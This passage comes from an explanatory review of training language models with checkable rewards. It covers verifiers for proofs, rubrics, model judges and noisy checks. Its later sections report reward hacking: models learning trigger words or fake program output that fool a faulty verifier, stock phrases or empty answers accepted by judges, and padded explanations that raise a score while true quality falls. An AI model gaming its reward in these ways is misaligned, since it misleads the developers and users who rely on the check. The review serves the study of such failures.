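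Chen and colleagues then trained only on problems where all eight answers were wrong. Ordinary GRPO would have provided no training signal on these problems, because it subtracts the average score from each answer's score, which leaves zero when all the scores are equal. They instead gave every wrong answer a score of −1 and did not subtract the average, so training made those answers less probable and others more probable. On the difficult benchmarks, pass@256 rose above that of the original model.

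This weakens the argument from pass@256, but it doesn't prove that the model gained a new ability. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average has a 77% chance of failing all 256 attempts, so a problem can look unsolvable when it is only very hard. The gains from the researchers' final method were also small. At 256 attempts, it beat the original model by at most 0.4 points on three benchmarks and by 10 points on the fourth, the 2025 AIME, where 10 points is three problems out of 30. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that controlling the order of training problems can also take a model beyond its original limits.

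*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) suggests separating three jobs: keeping rare solutions, making reliable solutions more frequent, and discovering new ones. Ordinary RLVR mainly does the second. The rare solutions it loses are valuable because repeated attempts and a good verifier help most with problems the model solves only occasionally.

In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (November 2026), Bangera and Gupta examined the internal activity of a one-billion-parameter model at 13 points during RLVR. The model's accuracy on school arithmetic rose from 58.0% to 61.3%. They inserted errors into its working and trained simple classifiers to detect them from its internal activity. The classifiers scored between 0.80 and 0.84 throughout training, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The clearest internal change appeared where the model wrote its final answer. They concluded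 that training had changed only which of its existing ways of reasoning the model tended to use.

That is a broad conclusion from one small model that improved by three points. Pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9% in this experiment, contrary to the pattern Yue and colleagues found. But the test had 128 problems, so the rise amounts to three problems. The first measurement came after 200 training steps, so the experiment doesn't show what changed before then.

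On balance, these studies suggest that ordinary RLVR mostly makes existing abilities more reliable, at least in short runs on small models. The practical benefit can still be very large, because a right answer that appears once in 256 attempts is of little use unless somebody can recognize it, and training removes that need. On long tasks, ability and reliability also become harder to tell apart. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes a 40-step job about once in 7,500 attempts. At 98% per step, it succeeds 45% of the time, and anyone testing it on whole jobs would probably say it had learned to do something new.

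### How far the gains carry over

If practice on checkable tasks also improves a model at other tasks, the lack of a check for those other tasks matters less. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Where and What to Reward?* by training copies of one small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on 5,000 prompts each. They kept the training method fixed and varied the prompts and the source of the scores. Some copies learned from an answer key, and others from a reward model that was trained on human preferences and had no access to reference answers. The table gives some of the results in percent.

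| Training | MATH-500 | AIME | HumanEval (code) | AlpacaEval (chat) | Arena-Hard (chat) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, answer key | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training on mathematics raised the programming score by 24 points, although the prompts contained almost no programming. It also improved chat, but much less than training on chat did. More checkable data didn't close that gap. A model trained elsewhere on 230,000 checkable questions from many subjects scored only 30.3% on AlpacaEval and 65.0% on Arena-Hard.

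The last row fits poorly with Wei's law. Training on chat, with no check of correctness, improved performance in mathematics and code almost as much as training on mathematics with an answer key. Yin and colleagues suggest that the reward model may have learned to recognize good reasoning. They also found that training on only 1,000 prompts produced most of the gain on checkable tasks, so the training probably drew out abilities the model already had. A reward model may be good enough for that kind of training but not for training on millions of attempts at harder problems. Training with the answer key did slightly better on AIME, the hardest mathematics test in the table.

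*DeepSeek-R1* reports a similar limit in a much larger model. One stage of training, mainly on checkable reasoning tasks, raised the AIME score from 59.0% to 74.0%. On the chat benchmarks, AlpacaEval rose from 50.1% to 55.8%, but Arena-Hard fell from 77.0% to 73.2%. A later stage that included reward models for general requests raised AlpacaEval to 87.6% and Arena-Hard to 92.3%.

Gains carry over more easily between checkable tasks. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) reports that training Kimi K2.7 Code, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on 1,700 programming tasks raised its scores on all six outside benchmarks by 4.7 to 20.0 percentage points. Four of the benchmarks came out after the developers had collected the training tasks, so the training tasks can't have been copied from them. On one benchmark of projects lasting several hours, much longer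 than anything in training, the model completed 5 of 20 tasks, up from 1.

Training on one kind of work can also improve a model at another. *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (2026) describes training a model on 363 office tasks, such as editing spreadsheets and arranging calendars, with a program that checked the final state of the files and services. The model got better at software engineering, although the training included none. Both kinds of work require a model to keep track of a long task, and a successful attempt at an office task typically took 30 to 40 rounds of tool use.

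Training on one task doesn't always help with another on the same subject. In *Hybrid-Gym* (2026), training a model to write short scripts transferred poorly to fixing bugs in large codebases. Writing documentation for large codebases is a simple task, but training on it helped more, probably because the model had to find its way around the code.

The content of the practice also matters. *Continuous Learning from Executable Environments* (2026) trained a small model on checked solutions to practice tasks that a system had written from a manual. The model improved on 100 separate test tasks and did better than a model trained on solutions paired with the wrong requests. It learned by imitating checked work rather than through RLVR, but the result suggests that developers can use checks to produce useful training examples as well as scores.

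### What would refute the law

Wei's main evidence for his law is that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them so far. But he also says that virtually all popular benchmarks of the past ten years meet his first four conditions, because others would struggle to become popular. That leaves almost no popular benchmarks that fail those conditions to compare them with. The high success rate shows that AI has improved, but not that it improved because the benchmarks were checkable. Calling a task "solved" also requires a way to check it. Without a reliable way to grade business strategy, nobody could tell whether AI had mastered it, however good its advice was.

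A comparison within one model is more informative. DeepSeek-R1 was much better than the company's earlier V3 model at mathematics, but not much better at software engineering. Its developers said they had done little reinforcement learning on software engineering tasks because the tests took so long to run. This supports Wei's condition that checks must be fast. The later success of Kimi K2.7 Code supports it less directly, by showing that this kind of training works well for software engineering once developers have built suitable tasks and checks.

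Other evidence suggests that "proportional" is too strong. Language models learned to write fluent prose by imitating human text, although nobody has an automatic check for good prose, so the supply of good examples matters as well as the quality of the check. Models can also learn despite many random errors in a check, as Gupta and Joshi found.

The claim that AI will solve every checkable task has a different problem, which is that checking answers may not help a model find the right one. One example is finding the two prime factors of the number in a 2048-bit RSA key. Everyone agrees on what counts as a solution, and a computer can check vast numbers of proposed factors quickly and without error. The task meets all of Wei's conditions except continuous reward, since a wrong factor gives no hint of how to find the right one. Wei says that averaging many pass-or-fail results can supply a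 continuous reward, but if every attempt fails, the average is zero and the model has nothing to learn from. Developers could start with smaller numbers, but the model would still have to discover a method that works on large ones.

A defender of the law could reply that this task isn't "possible to solve". But then we would need a way to tell which tasks are possible before AI has solved them. Otherwise any task AI fails to solve could be called impossible, and no result could refute the law.

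A narrower version avoids this problem by covering only tasks that a model already solves occasionally and that a machine can check quickly and accurately. The claim is then that enough training will make the model succeed much more often at those tasks. It would be refuted if a model that solves a task, say, 5% of the time showed no improvement on new examples after long training with an accurate check. Most of the results from Tülu 3 onwards support this version.

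Testing the stronger claim, that AI learns tasks more easily the more checkable they are, requires experiments that change only the check. Researchers could train copies of one model on the same task with the same amount of computation, but delay the scores for some copies and make them less detailed for others. If all the copies improved equally, those properties of the check would not matter for that task. Karpathy predicts that uncheckable work will lag. He would be wrong if experts who didn't know which model they were judging found that a model trained only on checkable tasks improved just as much at work such as writing or strategy. The chat scores from Yin and colleagues are the closest evidence so far and support his prediction, but another language model did the judging.

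## Building verifiers where there is no answer key

No answer key can grade a proof, a doctor's advice or a research plan. Wei's law would predict slow progress on all three if their checkability were fixed, but Wei also pointed out that people can make a task easier to check by preparing for it. Researchers have since gone further by training models to do the checking. The best-documented case is mathematical proofs written in ordinary language.

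### Training a model to grade proofs

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that writes proofs and grades them without a reference solution. DeepSeek's earlier models had learned from final answers and often judged a proof valid even when it contained obvious errors.

The researchers collected 17,503 problems from the contest archive on the Art of Problem Solving website. An existing model wrote proofs and revised them several times. Mathematicians then scored a random sample of the proofs, giving 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a sound proof with minor errors or missing details, and 0 to a proof with a fatal error or gap.

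DeepSeek then trained a verifier to read a proof, list its flaws and give one of these scores. Its reward was

1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|

so a verdict of 0.5 on a proof that the experts had scored 0 earned 0.5.

This reward depends only on the score, so a verifier can earn it without finding the real error. If a proof goes wrong in line 12, a verifier that flags line 3, which is correct, and scores the proof 0 still earns the full reward. Its criticism would mislead anyone trying to repair the proof.

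To close the loophole, experts also graded a sample of the verifier's criticisms. DeepSeek used these grades to train a second model, the meta-verifier, which judges whether the reported flaws exist and whether they justify the verifier's score. DeepSeek multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's mark, so the verifier now earned less reward if it invented a flaw, even when its score was right.

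On proofs held back from training, the average quality of the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the scores stayed as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier measured that quality, and the verifier had been trained to get high marks from it, so part of the rise could come from criticisms that the meta-verifier wrongly approves.

### Rewarding honest self-assessment

The verifier's scores then served as the reward for training a generator. At first, when the generator had to write a proof and assess it in the same reply, it tended to call the proof correct even if the verifier could easily find flaws. DeepSeek therefore rewarded both parts of the reply:

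reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × assessment score

The assessment score is a measure of how closely the generator's score for its own proof matches the verifier's, multiplied by the meta-verifier's mark for the written assessment. The table shows the highest reward the formula allows in each of six cases.

| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's score for the same proof | Highest possible reward |
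|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

When a proof fails, the generator gets a higher reward for reporting the failure than for claiming success, but a correct proof always gets a higher reward than either. The generator does best if it finds and repairs its errors before it finishes.

### Replacing the human labels

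As the generator improved, its errors became subtler and experts needed more time to find them. DeepSeek replaced the experts with repeated checking. The verifier writes many separate analyses of each new proof. When an analysis reports a flaw, the meta-verifier checks the report several times, and the flaw counts as real if most of those checks confirm it. If the meta-verifier confirms enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score, the proof receives that score. If it confirms no flaws, the proof receives a 1. DeepSeek discards the remaining proofs or sends them to experts.

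Without the meta-verifier to dismiss false alarms, repeated checking would reject almost every proof, even sound ones. Suppose a single analysis finds a subtle error 10% of the time and reports an imaginary error in a sound proof 5% of the time. If 64 analyses are independent, there is a 99.9% chance that at least one finds the real error, but also a 96% chance that at least one reports an error in a sound proof.

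DeepSeek alternated between improving the verifier and the generator. In the last two rounds, automatic labels replaced human ones entirely. Shao and colleagues report that these labels agreed well with expert judgment, but give no figures.

### Who graded the results

For each of the hardest problems, the finished model wrote 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times. It then used the criticisms to rewrite the best proofs, stopping after 16 rounds or once a proof passed all 64 checks. Mathematicians graded the top proofs and judged that the model had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), and four from China's 2024 national olympiad, with partial credit for a fifth. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an American undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90.

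Experts also graded its proofs on IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 olympiad-style problems. On the easier half, it beat the version of Google's Deep Think that had reached gold-medal level at the IMO, and on the harder half it was competitive.

The remaining results rely on scores from DeepSeek's own verifier. DeepSeekMath-V2's proofs scored higher than those of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 problems at the level of a Chinese school competition. Its proofs of problems shortlisted for the 2024 IMO also scored higher after repeated revision. The comparison with other models favours DeepSeekMath-V2 because it was trained to write proofs that this verifier accepts and they were not, so the expert grades are much stronger evidence.

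Other developers have since reused the method. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) applies the same search to a model with 30 billion parameters. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger system from the chip company Nvidia. Official graders gave it 30 out of 42 at the 2026 IMO, one point above the gold-medal threshold. Nvidia kept most of DeepSeek's reward but dropped the part for honest self-assessment, so that part isn't essential for a gold medal.

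Chen (2026) reports in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that a model from the Chinese social media company RedNote did better still, earning all 42 points, while the best AI systems of 2025 had earned 35. According to InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026), Huawei also announced a perfect score, which only seven of the 666 human contestants achieved. We can't tell from a perfect score how a model learned, so Nvidia's result is more direct evidence for DeepSeek's method.

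### Rubrics

A proof has to meet one standard, which is that every step follows. Medical advice can be accurate but leave out something vital. Developers deal with this by giving each question its own rubric, in which every criterion has a weight. A judge decides which criteria an answer meets, and a program turns the verdicts into a reward. In the version that Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe, desirable features have positive weights and undesirable ones have negative weights. Ignoring the minus signs,

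reward = (weights of good features present + weights of bad features absent) / sum of all weights

Suppose a parent asks about a child's fever. The rubric gives 5 for explaining when to seek urgent care, 3 for asking the child's age, and −4 for recommending aspirin, which can be dangerous for children. An answer that explains when to seek care but neither asks the child's age nor recommends aspirin scores (5 + 4)/12, or 0.75.

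Doctors wrote the rubrics for HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations. To avoid the expense of hiring experts, *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) used a language model to write 7 to 20 criteria for each question in medicine and science, based on a reference answer.

*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) did something similar for research plans, which are slow and expensive to test by experiment. A language model read thousands of machine-learning papers and extracted from each one a research goal, ten criteria for a good plan and a summary of what the researchers had done. The generator received only the goal. The grader was a copy of the generator from before training, so any advantage it had came from also receiving the criteria and the summary.

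Twenty-five experts spent 225 hours comparing plans from the original and trained models for 100 goals. They preferred the trained model's plans 70% of the time and rated them 7.9 out of 10 on average, compared with 7.3 for the original model's. They found the new plans more thorough but also more complicated, and preferred them on feasibility only 36% of the time. Nobody carried out the plans, so the study doesn't show whether they work.

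The specific criteria improved the plans. When the researchers trained a smaller model using only seven general guidelines, such as having no overlooked flaws, its plans met 20.9% of the criteria on a validation set, compared with 29.7% under the full method. Training the smaller model to imitate the summaries made its plans worse.

Rubrics can also supply a noisy reward, because a judge may give different verdicts on the same answer. Yin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RAR^2*, reduce the noise by asking for five verdicts on each criterion for each of 16 answers. If φ is the correlation between two verdicts on the same answer, the average of K verdicts has a reliability of

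Kφ / (1 + (K − 1)φ)

Reliability is the share of the variation in the average verdicts that comes from real differences between answers, as the judge sees them. If one verdict has a reliability (φ) of 0.2, the average of five has a reliability of about 0.56. The method drops a criterion from a training step when the verdicts give too little evidence that reliability is at least 0.5.

On HealthBench, more than 40% of the criteria gave unstable verdicts during training. Filtering them out raised a 30-billion-parameter model's score from 69.7 to 74.3, as graded by a model judge. Both versions averaged five verdicts, so the gain came from dropping criteria. To check the reward separately, three experts assessed 100 training samples. The filtered reward agreed with them more than 95% of the time, 11 to 26 percentage points more often than the unfiltered one, depending on the judge.

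Human comparisons don't always give a result as clear as the one for research plans. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), raters compared reports by a rubric-trained research agent with those of a similar model on 30 questions. The agent won 12, tied 10 and lost 8. If the two were equally good, one or the other would win at least 12 of the 20 untied questions by chance about half the time.

Developers can also combine rubrics with answer keys. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) mentions a study in which using exact checks for closed questions and rubrics for open ones worked better than using either alone. Rubrics suit medicine and science because experts can often list in advance what a good answer must contain. They suit fiction less well, since two stories can have the same elements and differ greatly in quality. In any field, a generator may learn to satisfy the wording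 of a criterion without fulfilling its purpose.

### Judges that reason before scoring

A rubric gives reliable scores only if the judge applying it is reliable. Mahmoud and colleagues compared several judges with a panel of three leading models on medical answers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the panel on 92% of criteria, the cheaper GPT-4o-mini on 83%, and Qwen3-30B-A3B on only 62%. The Qwen model was far too lenient, crediting a criterion that the panel had rejected in 37% of its verdicts and rejecting one that the panel had credited in only 1%.

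Goel and colleagues used a closely related Qwen model as their grader and also found such models too lenient. To correct this, they had the grader list a plan's weaknesses before scoring each criterion. This made it stricter and brought its verdicts closer to those of Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger model.

Reasoning models can write a much longer analysis before they score. In *RAR^2*, the judge's agreement with experts rose as its reasoning effort increased, both on medical questions and on questions from finance and law. When the judge always chose the most probable next word, which removes the randomness from its verdicts, the verdicts became more consistent, but agreement with experts was more than 15% lower than with high reasoning effort.

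Judges also improve as general models do. In *Open Rubric System* (2026), replacing a 30-billion-parameter judge with a 235-billion-parameter one raised the average score on tests of judging from 84.9 to 89.4. Neither model was specially trained as a judge, unlike DeepSeek's verifier, whose training required experts to score proofs first.

### Votes, peers and probabilities

A model can even produce its own answer key. In the simplest version, it answers a question many times and the training program treats the most common answer as correct. If 7 of 16 answers are 77 and the other nine are all different, the seven score 1 and training makes 77 more common. This method needs short answers that a program can compare, and it helps only if the most common answer is usually right. If 77 is wrong, training reinforces the mistake, and later rounds of answers become less likely to correct it.

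Feng and colleagues, whose models answer in turn after reading the earlier answers, used the last answer in place of the vote. They then measured how much each earlier model's own answer helped it to predict the final one:

r = ln P(final answer, given the question and its own answer) − ln P(final answer, given the question)

Each earlier model trains on its own answer with a weight of 1/(1 + e^(r/3)). The weight is about 0.27 if that answer made the final one 20 times more probable, 0.5 if it made no difference, and about 0.73 if it made the final one 20 times less probable. The last model trains on the final answer at full weight, and the order of the models changes between rounds.

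The reasoning behind these weights is that a model that already agrees with the group has less to learn. But training on an answer makes it more probable, so the method most strongly reinforces the answers that agree least with the final one. The useful learning may come mainly from the model in last place. The gains of 2 to 4 points in mathematics levelled off with repeated training. Feng and colleagues report that neither ordinary self-training nor training on majority votes explains the gains. All the test problems had numerical answers, so the results don't show that the method would work for medicine or writing.

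A model's probabilities can also provide a reward when people have a reference answer but no program can reliably compare it with the model's answer. The model writes out its reasoning, and a program calculates how much more probable the reference answer has become, using the formula for r with the reference answer in place of the final one. Suppose the question is why ice floats, and the reference answer is "because ice is less dense than liquid water". Reasoning that raises the probability of this answer from 1% to 20% receives a reward of ln 20, or about 3.0. No judge has to decide whether "ice weighs less per litre" means the same as the reference answer.

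Comparing output with a reference answer suits questions in science and medicine that have one right answer but many ways to word it. The method is much less suited to writing, because a good essay may look nothing like the reference essay.

Mahmoud and colleagues tested a related signal, but used it to monitor training, not as a reward. They showed a model the rubric, had it write answers, and calculated how much less probable those answers became when the rubric was hidden. The difference shrinks as the model learns to write such answers without seeing the rubric. Across four training runs in medicine and science, this measure correlated at 0.91 to 0.97 with the scores from the panel of leading models. That is encouraging, but the correlation might weaken if training rewarded the measure directly.

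### Who checks the verifier

A meta-verifier can be wrong too, and so can any model added to check it. DeepSeek stopped at the meta-verifier because reviewing a reported flaw is easier than finding one, which is also Christiano's argument. If a criticism says that step 7 divides by x − y, which is zero when x equals y, the meta-verifier has to check only step 7 and whether the proof has ruled out that case. Shao and colleagues add that models learn to review criticisms from fewer examples, though they give no figures for this either.

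When each level of checking is easier than the one below, people can do the final check. Experts can grade a sample of short criticisms and train a model on the grades instead of searching every proof for errors. The same applies to rubrics. In Goel and colleagues' study, experts judged 84% of the criteria they saw to be at least necessary for a good plan, and rating the criteria took them far less time than carrying out the plans would have.

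This works only for what somebody has written down. Experts can judge the ten criteria in a rubric and still overlook a missing eleventh. If the verifier reports no error in any of its analyses of a proof, the meta-verifier has nothing to examine, and DeepSeek's procedure labels the proof correct. Filtering out unstable verdicts doesn't help either, because a judge that makes the same mistake every time passes the filter. A model that learns from its own majority vote has no outside check.

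Moshkov and colleagues measured how often errors go unreported. In Nvidia's system, two differently trained versions of its model judged each proof eight times each, and the system accepted the proof only if it got full marks all 16 times. The researchers compared the results with the verdicts of a jury of leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on 300 proofs, most of them difficult cases. The system rejected 81% of the proofs that the jury considered correct, but accepted only 1% of those the jury considered flawed. Accepting proofs with 14 full marks out of 16 would have raised the share of flawed proofs accepted to 17%. The strict rule made sense because a rejected proof could still be revised, while accepting one ended the search.

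Of the 25 proofs that the system accepted, 23 received full marks from the jury and one lost a point for a formality. The last, which received no points, relied on a symmetry that didn't hold, and a counterexample refuted its conclusion. The error is easy to confirm once somebody has the counterexample, but all 16 judgments missed it, as did eight more by a third version of the model.

The jury can miss errors too, so the true share of flawed proofs that the system accepts may be higher than 1%. At the 2026 IMO, the system's verifier and the jury both put its total at about 32 points, while the official graders gave it 30. The entire difference came from two problems on which the graders awarded one point each. This gap is weak evidence, but it fits Moshkov and colleagues' explanation that the models miss the same kinds of errors. If they do, adding another model to the jury may not help,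 and the developers would need human graders or a formal proof checker to find the remaining errors.

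## What happens when a model is trained against a flawed check

The third premise is that checks stay reliable when models are trained hard against them. Some studies conclude that an imperfect check is good enough for training, while others find that a few errors can ruin a model. Gupta and Joshi found that most of these results are compatible once we separate random errors from errors a model can learn to trigger.

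### How random errors weaken the reward

A verifier's errors are random if they depend only on whether an answer is right, and not on its wording, format or topic. If FPR is again the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts, and FNR the share of right answers that it rejects, a right answer earns an average reward of 1 − FNR and a wrong answer earns FPR. The difference is

J = 1 − FPR − FNR

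If the verifier accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones, right answers get an average reward of 0.8 and wrong ones 0.1, so J, the difference, is 0.7.

Training compares each answer's reward with the average for its group. If a share p of the answers is right, the average reward is FPR + pJ. Subtracting this from the two rewards above leaves

right answer: J(1 − p)

wrong answer: −Jp

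A perfect verifier would put right answers 1 − p above the average score and wrong answers p below it, so random errors multiply the learning signal by J. In the earlier example, where a quarter of the answers were right, a J of 0.7 shrinks these distances from 0.75 and 0.25 to 0.525 and 0.175. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which changes the factor from 0.7 to about 0.68 in this example.

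In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) used a simplified mathematical model to work out how this affects a whole training run. If J is positive, the share of wrong answers shrinks towards zero, and the errors affect only how long this takes. If J is zero, the rewards carry no information and the model doesn't improve. If J is negative, wrong answers take over. They then trained a small language model on Python tasks while flipping some of the verdicts, and its accuracy rose or fell as the sign of J predicted.

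Real training runs stop before wrong answers disappear, so slower learning can still produce a worse model. Gupta and Joshi report that the model in these experiments scored 20.8 with accurate verdicts. With a J of 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most of the errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives.

The best-known evidence that models tolerate random errors comes from Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*. They reversed the rewards on 40% of the training questions, so that wrong answers to those questions earned the reward and right ones didn't, which gives a J of 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, while it reached 75.85% when all the rewards were correct. When they reversed half of the rewards, which makes J zero, the model didn't learn.

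Other models may tolerate fewer wrong rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% of the rewards were reversed, although J was still 0.4. Qwen2.5 models may also have seen MATH-500 before. Gupta and Joshi cite a test in which a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, received the first 60% of each problem and reproduced the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Random rewards raised that Qwen model's score by 21.4 points, not far below the 29.1 from correct rewards. The rewards clearly mattered in Lv and colleagues' experiment, since the model learned nothing when half were wrong, but 72% probably overstates how well a typical model would do.

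### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, studied verifier errors that depend on what the model writes. They trained two small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, whose answers a program can always compute correctly, and built faults into the verifier. Both models started at about 20% accuracy and reached about 90% when trained with a perfect verifier.

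One faulty verifier accepted any answer that contained the word "Certainly", and another accepted any answer that contained "python". Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 64.3% with the first fault and 0.6% with the second, compared with 85.6% in a separate training run with a perfect verifier. The model trained with the "python" fault started at about 20%, so its accuracy fell during training.

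A model that solves 20% of the sums earns 0.2 on average for an ordinary answer and 1 for any answer with the trigger word, so training quickly makes the word more common. When the word was "Certainly", adding it didn't interfere with the arithmetic, and the model went on reasoning much as before. But once every answer contains the word, every answer earns the same reward and the model stops learning. When the word was "python", the model learned to write something that looked like a program, followed by a made-up result. Training rewarded these answers although nearly all of them were wrong.

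This is hard to predict from J early in training. Few answers contain the trigger at that point, so the verifier makes few errors and J is close to 1. By the end, nearly every answer contains it, the verifier accepts everything, and J is zero.

Egashira and colleagues found that the outcome depends mainly on how often the model already uses the trigger and whether its answers with the trigger are better or worse than its other answers. A common trigger that goes with bad answers leads to collapse, and one that goes with good answers leads to a plateau. A rare trigger that goes with bad answers usually fades, because the model seldom produces it and the correct rewards discourage it.

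A verifier that makes fewer errors can do more harm. In another experiment, the verifier accepted any answer close enough to the right one, and accuracy improved but levelled off too low. The researchers then stopped the verifier from accepting near misses on one side of the right answer, which removed some of its errors and added none. The results got worse, probably because the rewards now pushed the model to err consistently in one direction.

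False negatives did much less damage. One verifier rejected every answer written in English, so at first it rejected nearly every correct answer. The Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic, though later than usual.

### How often real verifiers make these errors

Rule-based answer checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers. The problem is worse outside mathematics. Gupta and Joshi report that these checkers reject 42% to 65% of correct answers to general science questions, where answers can be worded in more ways. In an audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% were correct. Four configurations of common checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers that were mathematically identical to the answer key. In one training study, fixing such errors raised the final score modestly, from 51.8 to 54.5.

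Model judges mostly err by accepting wrong answers. On the 500 mathematics problems mentioned earlier, the error rates give a J of about 0.90 for the rule-based checker and about 0.50 for the judge. If the judge's errors were random, it would provide about half the learning signal, but many of them follow a pattern. Researchers tested judges with replies that contained only a symbol or a stock opening phrase and no solution. Llama-3-70B accepted an average of 80.6% of these replies, GPT-4o 14.6%, and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 6.0%.

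Models find these weaknesses during training without any help. In one run that Gupta and Joshi describe, 94% of a model's outputs became the same two-word phrase. In another study, five of ten runs on mathematics problems collapsed within about 170 steps, mostly into empty answers.

Some errors in a check follow a pattern that a model can't exploit. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) describes training models from three families with test suites that miss some bugs. Programs with real bugs received close to half of the reward given to programs that only the weaker tests accepted. Yet these programs didn't become more common during training, and Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy on new tasks hardly changed. One possible reason is that each suite missed different bugs, so a model couldn't learn a single habit that would pass them all.

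*Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) tested this idea with a tiny model and 64 multiplication problems. For each problem, the verifier accepted the right answer and one wrong answer. The researchers kept the number of errors fixed and varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer. Before training, about 13% of rewarded answers were wrong. When the accepted wrong answer was different for every problem, this share fell to 2.5% and the model's accuracy reached 97%. When it was the same for every problem, the share ended at 16% on average, though it varied a lot between runs, and accuracy reached only 84%.

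This happens because the model uses the same parameters for every problem. Training on a problem whose check accepts a wrong answer makes the model more likely to give that answer on other problems, and training on a problem whose check rejects it makes the model less likely to do so. When the researchers gave each problem its own copy of the model, the difference disappeared. The exact results depended on the size of the training steps, and nobody has measured the effect in a full-sized language model.

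### When the score rises and the work gets worse

In most real tasks, nobody knows the true quality of every answer, so the reward can rise while the work gets worse without anyone noticing. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a task where a program can calculate the true score. A set of rules allows or blocks an action based on ten features, such as the user's role. The model must explain a decision by naming the features that caused it. There are only 124,416 possible situations, so a program can work out exactly which features mattered. The true score is highest when the model names those features and no others.

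The model's true score before this training was 0.731. The table shows its score after 150 steps with different checks. Where there are two figures, they come from two runs.

| Check used in training | True score afterwards |
|---|---|
| Exact check | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Exact check with one rule missing | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Model judge | 0.865 |
| Exact check that misreads 5% of features | 0.821 |
| Whether the decision was right | 0.714 |
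| Exact check that misreads 15% of features | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Whether the named features were enough to settle the decision | 0.667, 0.639 |

The last check is a common way to grade explanations, but naming extra features never lowers the score, so the model learned to name almost every feature, for example eight when only three mattered. In the first run, the check gave the final model 0.940, while its true score had fallen to 0.667. With the check that graded only the decision, nearly every answer passed, so 137 of the 150 steps taught the model nothing.

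The missing rule did little harm because the check still ranked most explanations correctly, and training depends mainly on ranking. Random errors can do more than slow improvement. When the check misread each of ten features 15% of the time, about 80% of explanations were affected, and the model ended up worse than it started.

The researchers repeated the experiment with other software and a second model. The check that rewarded extra features lowered the true score in all ten of these runs, but only by 0.02 to 0.10 relative to exact training, compared with about 0.22 in the original experiment. None of the several explanations they tested accounted for the difference. The direction of the effect therefore seems reliable, but not its size.

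Mahmoud and colleagues found a similar pattern with rubrics. They trained models on medical and scientific questions with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Every 25 steps, they measured the share of the judge's newly credited criteria that a panel of three leading models unanimously rejected. With the weaker judge, the share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend.

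On HealthBench, the model trained with the weaker judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. The model trained with the stronger judge was still improving when training ended. Most of the weaker judge's mistakes were ordinary ones, such as crediting an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion.

The stronger judge didn't solve the whole problem. When the panel compared medical answers using the rubric, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions, but without the rubric it preferred the original model on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete but longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, and only 9% was for penalizing errors or unwanted content. The comparison relies on model judges, which may be biased by answer length, but it suggests that a better judge can't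 make up for a rubric that omits important criteria.

Reward hacking may also affect a model's behaviour on other tasks. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues studied the kind of training companies use for their products. Li and colleagues cite this work as evidence that reward hacking in such training spread into broader misconduct. If so, a false positive can cause harm beyond wrong answers to one kind of question, and experiments that measure only accuracy on the training task would miss it.

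### Why more judges don't always help

If one judge makes mistakes, an obvious response is to ask several. But Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading model judges provided only about as much information as two independent ones, because they tended to make the same mistakes. In a simple model where every pair of judges has the same correlation r, n judges are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

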